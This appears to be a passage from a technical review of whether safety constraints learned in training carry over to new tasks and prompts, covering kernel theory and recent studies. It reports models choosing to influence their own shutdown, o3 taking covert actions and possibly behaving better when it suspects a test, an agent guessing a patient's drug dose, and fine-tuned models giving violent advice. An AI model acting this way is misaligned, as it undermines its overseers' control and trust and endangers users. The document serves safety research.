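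Imitation error is an imperfect measure of safety. Suppose a system has two independent parts, and the worst disturbance always acts on the weaker one. The stronger part's controller can then vary somewhat without changing the worst-case cost, so a student could differ from the safe teacher in that part and be just as safe. The safe controllers also come from an approximate numerical search, and any errors in that search would make the teacher harder to predict on new tasks, for reasons unrelated to safety.

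The explanation is plausible for the quadcopter that avoids cubes. The safe route to one target might pass to the left of a cube and the route to a neighbouring target to the right. A student trained on only 30 targets may not have learned where the route switches sides, and averaging the two routes could take the quadcopter into the cube. But a new target also leads the quadcopter through new positions and speeds, so the test error reflects both new tasks and new states. The teachers, which were also neural networks, differed in training length too, with up to 1,000 epochs for the safe ones and 200 for the unsafe one. Slutzky and colleagues did not estimate Lipschitz constants in this setting or report how often the students entered the cubes.

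In the customer-record experiment, a correct warning counts as an error if its wording differs from the teacher's. The safe demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe ones 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions were extra steps that the rules required. On new tasks, the safe student's error was 9 percentage points higher than the unsafe student's. Failing to match three-quarters of the extra steps would be enough to produce that gap. The student may have left out the warnings, which would be a safety failure, or just worded them differently. The reported scores are matching rates, which don't distinguish between these cases, although the benchmark has an automatic check for compliance with the rules.

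All three settings also lack a control teacher whose behaviour is equally intricate for reasons unrelated to safety. The results show that these safe teachers are harder to imitate on new tasks, but not that safety itself is the reason. The theory supports the narrower explanation that a constraint transfers poorly when the required action changes quickly from one task to another. A rule that requires the same action in every task should not have this problem. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. This would be a form of feature learning in which the network represents tasks similarly if they call for similar safe actions.

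### New states within a task and new tasks

The linear experiment had 800 × 400 = 320,000 training examples but only 800 training tasks. The number of tasks is the relevant sample size for judging whether a constraint holds on a new task, because examples from the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

The number of tasks also limits what a test can show. Suppose a student obeyed every rule on all six of the new customer-record tasks. If those tasks were independent draws, this would show with 95% confidence only that the student breaks a rule on fewer than 39% of such tasks. For ten new quadcopter targets, the limit would be 26%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 tasks with no violations, however many trajectories the test includes for each.

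Coverage of tasks may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' results look so much better. Their danger zone and the quadcopter's cubes both stayed in fixed places, and each task was a goal that varied in two dimensions. But Zhang and colleagues' agent practised with a new goal in every episode, while the quadcopter student trained on 30 goals. In the linear system, 55 independent numbers specify each task, so even 64,000 training tasks leave large gaps. The comparison with the quadcopter is loose, because Zhang and colleagues counted entries into the danger zone's core, while the quadcopter experiment measured how much the student differed from its teacher.

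An agent's ability to reach its goals can also fail when a new task is far enough from the training tasks. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to move between four connected rooms. For 20,000 episodes all the goals were in one room, and then they switched to the diagonally opposite one. All six algorithms got worse at reaching the goal after the switch. GCSL-NF returned to its earlier level, but only after further training. The experiment had no safety constraint, so it doesn't show whether a constraint would have failed sooner than the ability to reach goals did.

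A new layout can fall under either heading, depending on what the policy receives as input. If a policy cannot observe where the danger zone is, training cannot teach it to avoid a zone that has moved. An engineer could add the zone's position to the input, but training would then have to cover enough different positions. Seeing the change is not enough, since the CoinRun agents could see that the coin had moved and generally still ran to the end of the level.

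## Experiments with language models

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The state is therefore a text, which in a chat is the user's prompt and everything before it. When the model works as an agent, the text also includes the agent's past actions and their results. Almost every text is new, so developers nearly always rely on trained constraints holding at unseen states.

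### Measuring the distance between texts

Researchers measure how close two prompts are by comparing the model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute while processing a text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers compare activations because counting shared words is a poor way to measure closeness. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its words with "How do I kill a python?", but it needs the same sort of answer as "My program has frozen, what now?"

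Activation similarity is only part of the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a matrix of weights, and let g list the rates at which the model's output changes with the layer's results. For a single token, this layer adds

(h · h′)(g · g′)

to the kernel between two texts. The first factor is the similarity of the activations. The second is large when the output depends on the layer's results in the same way for both texts. If it is negative, training that raises the output for one text tends to lower it for the other, however similar their activations are.

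### Whether fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel

Developers pretrain a model on a vast amount of text, then train it further (fine-tune it) on a smaller dataset to add constraints such as refusing certain requests. The kernel at the start of fine-tuning reflects the features learned in pretraining. If that kernel stayed fixed, the linearised formula would predict how training on each fine-tuning example changes the model's outputs on other inputs.

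In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks. They use "kernel behaviour" to mean linearised training that starts from pretrained weights.

The kernel performed well only when the engineer posed the task with a meaningful prompt. To classify film reviews, for example, the engineer can add "It was ___" after the review and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank, instead of attaching a new output layer to the model. When the kernel performed well, it could often describe the course of fine-tuning too.

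Malladi and colleagues explain this by how little the model has to change. The task is to fill in a blank, which these models already did in pretraining, so a good enough model almost solves it before fine-tuning starts. This agrees with the earlier condition for lazy training, that a smaller correction keeps the kernel closer to fixed. It also suggests that a constraint close to the model's existing behavior will spread as the initial kernel predicts, while one that reverses established behavior may change the kernel.

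Most developers fine-tune with the Adam optimiser, which changes the kernel formula. Early in training, Adam roughly follows only the sign of each gradient entry. The kernel then becomes the product of one state's gradient with the signs of the other's, and it is no longer symmetric. Suppose the gradients at states A and B are (3, 1) and (1, −2). Under ordinary gradient descent, the kernel between them is 1 in both directions. Under the sign-based kernel, training that raises the output at B raises it at A by 2 units, but training that raises it at A lowers it at B by 1. A constraint that carries over from B to A therefore may not carry over from A to B. Malladi and colleagues also cite a result that no kernel describes Adam in general late in training with large batches.

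Later work mostly supports the kernel account. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the theory to networks that include transformer decoders, the architecture of most current language models. It proves that if such a network is wide enough, its kernel stays stable during fine-tuning from pretrained weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regularised fine-tuning stays in the linearised regime. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), kernel predictions reached 90% of the accuracy of real fine-tuning on financial, legal and psychological tasks.

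Two models with similar accuracy can behave differently at individual states. If fine-tuning answers 80% of questions correctly and the kernel reaches 90% of that accuracy, the kernel answers 72% correctly. If the two made their errors on entirely different questions, they would disagree on 48% of questions. These results therefore do not show whether the kernel can predict that a particular constraint holds at a particular prompt.

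### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to have no preference about when someone shuts them down. They reason that an agent without such a preference has no motive to resist shutdown. The constraint requires the agent to choose at random between a short run and a long one, and then to do the task as well as possible in the time it has.

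They first used small grid worlds in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and on the i-th run a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here k is the number of run lengths available, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below one. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, and the power of λ lowers the reward for repeating a choice. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run in all four runs so far has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if it chooses the long run again and by 1.23 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths. It earns the most by choosing each length with probability 0.5.

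Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. On 200 grids with new designs, agents trained with this reward scored about 0.75 on neutrality, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. If the split was the same in every grid, 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. The agents trained with this reward also scored 0.74 on usefulness, compared with at most 0.67 for the ordinary agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls the trained agents near-optimal on both measures, which is too generous for these new grids. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the training grids greatly improved the test scores.

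A later version of the study fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option for a short run, and a good and a bad option for a long one. On 500 prompts from new families of tasks, both models chose the two good options almost equally often, with a neutrality above 0.99.

A harder test used a type of choice absent from training, in which the model could give up points to make a long run more likely. For example, suppose a run is equally likely to be short, with a score of 4, or long, with a score of 10. The model can raise the chance of a long run to 90% by giving up one point regardless of length. This lowers the scores to 3 and 9 but raises the average from 7 to 8.4. A model that maximises its average score would accept the trade, while a neutral one would not.

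| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest option | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The constraint partly carried over. Qwen's probability fell from above 0.5 to below it, and Llama's moved further away from 0.5. Training had rewarded random choice, but if it had only made the models more erratic, the probabilities would have moved towards 0.5 without passing it.

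The two rows of the table suggest very different levels of remaining influence on shutdown. If the model always takes its most likely option, it almost never influences shutdown. But language models often sample from their probabilities instead. If the probability of influencing shutdown is 0.30 at each choice, a model that faced ten such choices independently would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once.

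Llama also generalised too broadly. In a control test, influencing shutdown improved the score for every run length, so a neutral model should have chosen it, but the trained Llama tended to avoid it. Qwen mostly distinguished this case from those where it should not influence shutdown. Cullen and colleagues note the hypothesis that neutrality should generalise well because it is a simple condition and run lengths are easy to observe, but they have not yet compared neutrality with other constraints. The hypothesis fits the control-policy experiments of Slutzky and colleagues, where safe behaviour that depended strongly on the task generalised poorly.

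### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% after.

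The models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. As an extreme example, a model might never act covertly when it suspects a test but do so 13% of the time otherwise. If the only effect of training were to make it suspect a test in 97% of evaluations, the measured rate would fall to 0.4% without any improvement in ordinary use. The researchers did not claim that this had happened, but they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the drop.

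### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) examines whether later training removes a constraint. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools and a second language model scores its safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Most requests are legitimate but can go wrong. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much.

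The four models in the study scored poorly on safety even though their developers had already given them safety training. One guessed a patient's new dose and entered it in the patient's record. The 15 other openly available models that Plaut tested also did poorly, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut suggests that the developers' safety training may not carry over to complex work with tools.

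Plaut then trained the four models on pairs of task records, using a method that raises the probability of the better record relative to the worse one. Some models learned from pairs that differed in safety, some from pairs that differed in helpfulness, and some from both in turn. The measure of persistence is

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

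where "both" means safety first and helpfulness second. If the three scores were 2.4, 1.4 and 2.6, in the order in which they first appear in the formula, persistence would be 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average was 84%, and it ranged from 64% to 105% across models and settings. Every test used tasks absent from training and a different scoring model from the one that had labelled the training data, so the safety gains did reach unseen states.

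When safety training came second, by contrast, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived on average. Plaut found a steady trade-off between safety and helpfulness scores across all runs. No run produced a model that was both very safe and very helpful, although the training data contained examples of such behaviour. The agents that stayed safe were less helpful than those trained only on helpfulness, so the safety that survived may have been largely a habit of asking before acting.

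The reason for the persistence is unclear. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so further training has little to correct. If so, the linearised formula would also predict little change at unseen states. The helpfulness training may instead have been ineffective, which Plaut doubts but cannot rule out.

Earlier studies of chat models, in which safety meant refusing harmful requests, found that even harmless further training could weaken safety. Plaut says the new result comes from a different setting and does not contradict them. The 84% persistence is based on average scores on one benchmark, so it does not mean that the agent stays safe on 84% of tasks.

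### When narrow training spreads too far

Fine-tuning can also spread behaviour unintentionally. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside its own domain. Both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside that domain, and the change must not come from a loss of ability. The definition therefore excludes a model that gives more bad medical advice after learning from bad medical advice. It covers the original case, which Betley and colleagues discovered. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

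In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the original model's activations predict where this behaviour will appear. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations. They gave each fine-tuned model 822 ordinary user prompts, chosen because a harmful answer was possible, and another model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. They measured each prompt's distance from the training prompts as one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the training prompts' average activations, both taken before fine-tuning.

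After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. It was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts were not just ones that had always drawn more harmful answers.

Distance predicts a single prompt's score much less precisely than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is linear with independent noise, a correlation of −0.73 across groups of 20 corresponds to about −0.23 across single prompts. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

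The correlation was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, after fine-tuning on insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that this model gave too few harmful answers for a clear pattern to appear. For Gemma, another model fine-tuned on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when they used straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity, because straight-line distance mainly tracked the overall size of the activations.

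The open-endedness of the prompts could also explain the results for the three kinds of bad advice, which account for eight of the 12 combinations. Prompts close to these datasets tended to be more open-ended, and a request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a translation. This explanation does not apply to insecure code, because closeness and open-endedness were not strongly linked there.

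The format of the training data also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as computer functions that return the same advice, the fine-tuned models gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate fell by 52.5% on average across the reformatted datasets. A fixed list of banned topics would not account for this effect, because the topics stayed the same.

### Personas and shared directions

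A popular rival explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona, a character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with unmodified models that they had instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. If fine-tuning simply switches on an evil persona, the harmful answers should be spread over the prompts in a similar way. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness:

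| Model | Fine-tuned | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Only fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in all four models. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But the average correlation for instructed models is close to zero mainly because Olmo and Gemma have strong correlations in opposite directions. The instructed and fine-tuned versions of Olmo are practically indistinguishable on this measure. The results are evidence against a persona that affects all prompts equally, but they are consistent with one that some prompts bring out more than others.

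Another explanation is that different harmful datasets all push a model's activations in the same direction. Li, Dai and colleagues found this for datasets with similar formats. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction from its activations cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. A repair based on one dataset can therefore make a model trained on another dataset more misaligned.

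### How far a kernel explains the spread

In a kernel account, pretraining supplies the features that determine which prompts count as similar, and fine-tuning moves the answers to similar prompts together. The distance results support the first half. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined the second half in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by measuring how fine-tuning shifted the activations.

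The experiments used two related Qwen models with 32 billion weights each. The shifts at training and test prompts had much in common. Combinations of 128 patterns from the training shifts could reproduce the test shifts with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The more a test prompt overlapped with the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more its shift resembled theirs. At the last token of the prompt, in a middle layer, a curve fitted to the overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in the similarity of the shifts. This fell to 3% when random directions replaced the training prompts.

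The relationship depended heavily on where they measured it. In the final layer the figure was 26%, and with activations averaged over the whole prompt it was 25% or less in both layers. The model predicts its answer from the last token of the prompt, so that token may be the best place to measure, but a kernel account would have to explain the difference between layers.

In the same study, a statistical model used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterward. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation between individual questions, which seems to be more than a single distance explains. Some of this may reflect the questions themselves, because the original pretrained model's scores already correlated at about 0.3 with those of the misaligned models. Fitting the statistical model also required scores from a fine-tuned model,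 whereas an engineer can calculate the distance before fine-tuning, using only the original model and the training prompts.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No schedule led to clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is expected if the kernel is fixed, because the schedule then affects how far training has progressed but not where it ends up. But the result is weak evidence for a fixed kernel, because a network that learns features could also reach similar solutions from the same starting point.

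Distance failed most clearly to predict harmfulness when the prompts changed only slightly. Li, Dai and colleagues took eight questions and either paraphrased them or added random tokens, which left the meaning largely intact. The harmfulness of the answers varied widely, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. They then fitted a direction in the original model's activations to the harmfulness scores from their 822 prompts. Position along this direction predicted the effects of the small changes better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

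This failure does not rule out a kernel, because distance from the average training prompt treats all directions alike and omits the factor g · g′, which can change the size and even the sign of the effect. A direct test would be to calculate the full gradient kernel before fine-tuning, predict how the answer to each prompt will change, and compare the predictions with the fine-tuned model's answers. Neither study did this, and Li, Dai and colleagues leave gradient-based comparisons to future work.

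The persona and kernel explanations are also compatible. If pretraining gave the model a feature for malicious speakers, that feature would make some prompts more similar under the kernel, and the effects of fine-tuning on harmful answers would spread between those prompts. Domingues and colleagues list further explanations, such as the intent implied by the training data and the properties of the training process. They argue that nobody can yet test these explanations against each other, because each rests on different models, data and training methods.

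Most studies report one overall rate of misalignment, often based on about fifty questions or fewer, and sometimes on fewer than ten. This rate depends on the scoring model and the threshold it uses. Domingues and colleagues instead measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets with the same procedure. Some models with nearly the same overall rate differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. A single distance might therefore predict how much a model's answers to a prompt will change, but it cannot predict whether the model will become more deceptive or more discriminatory.
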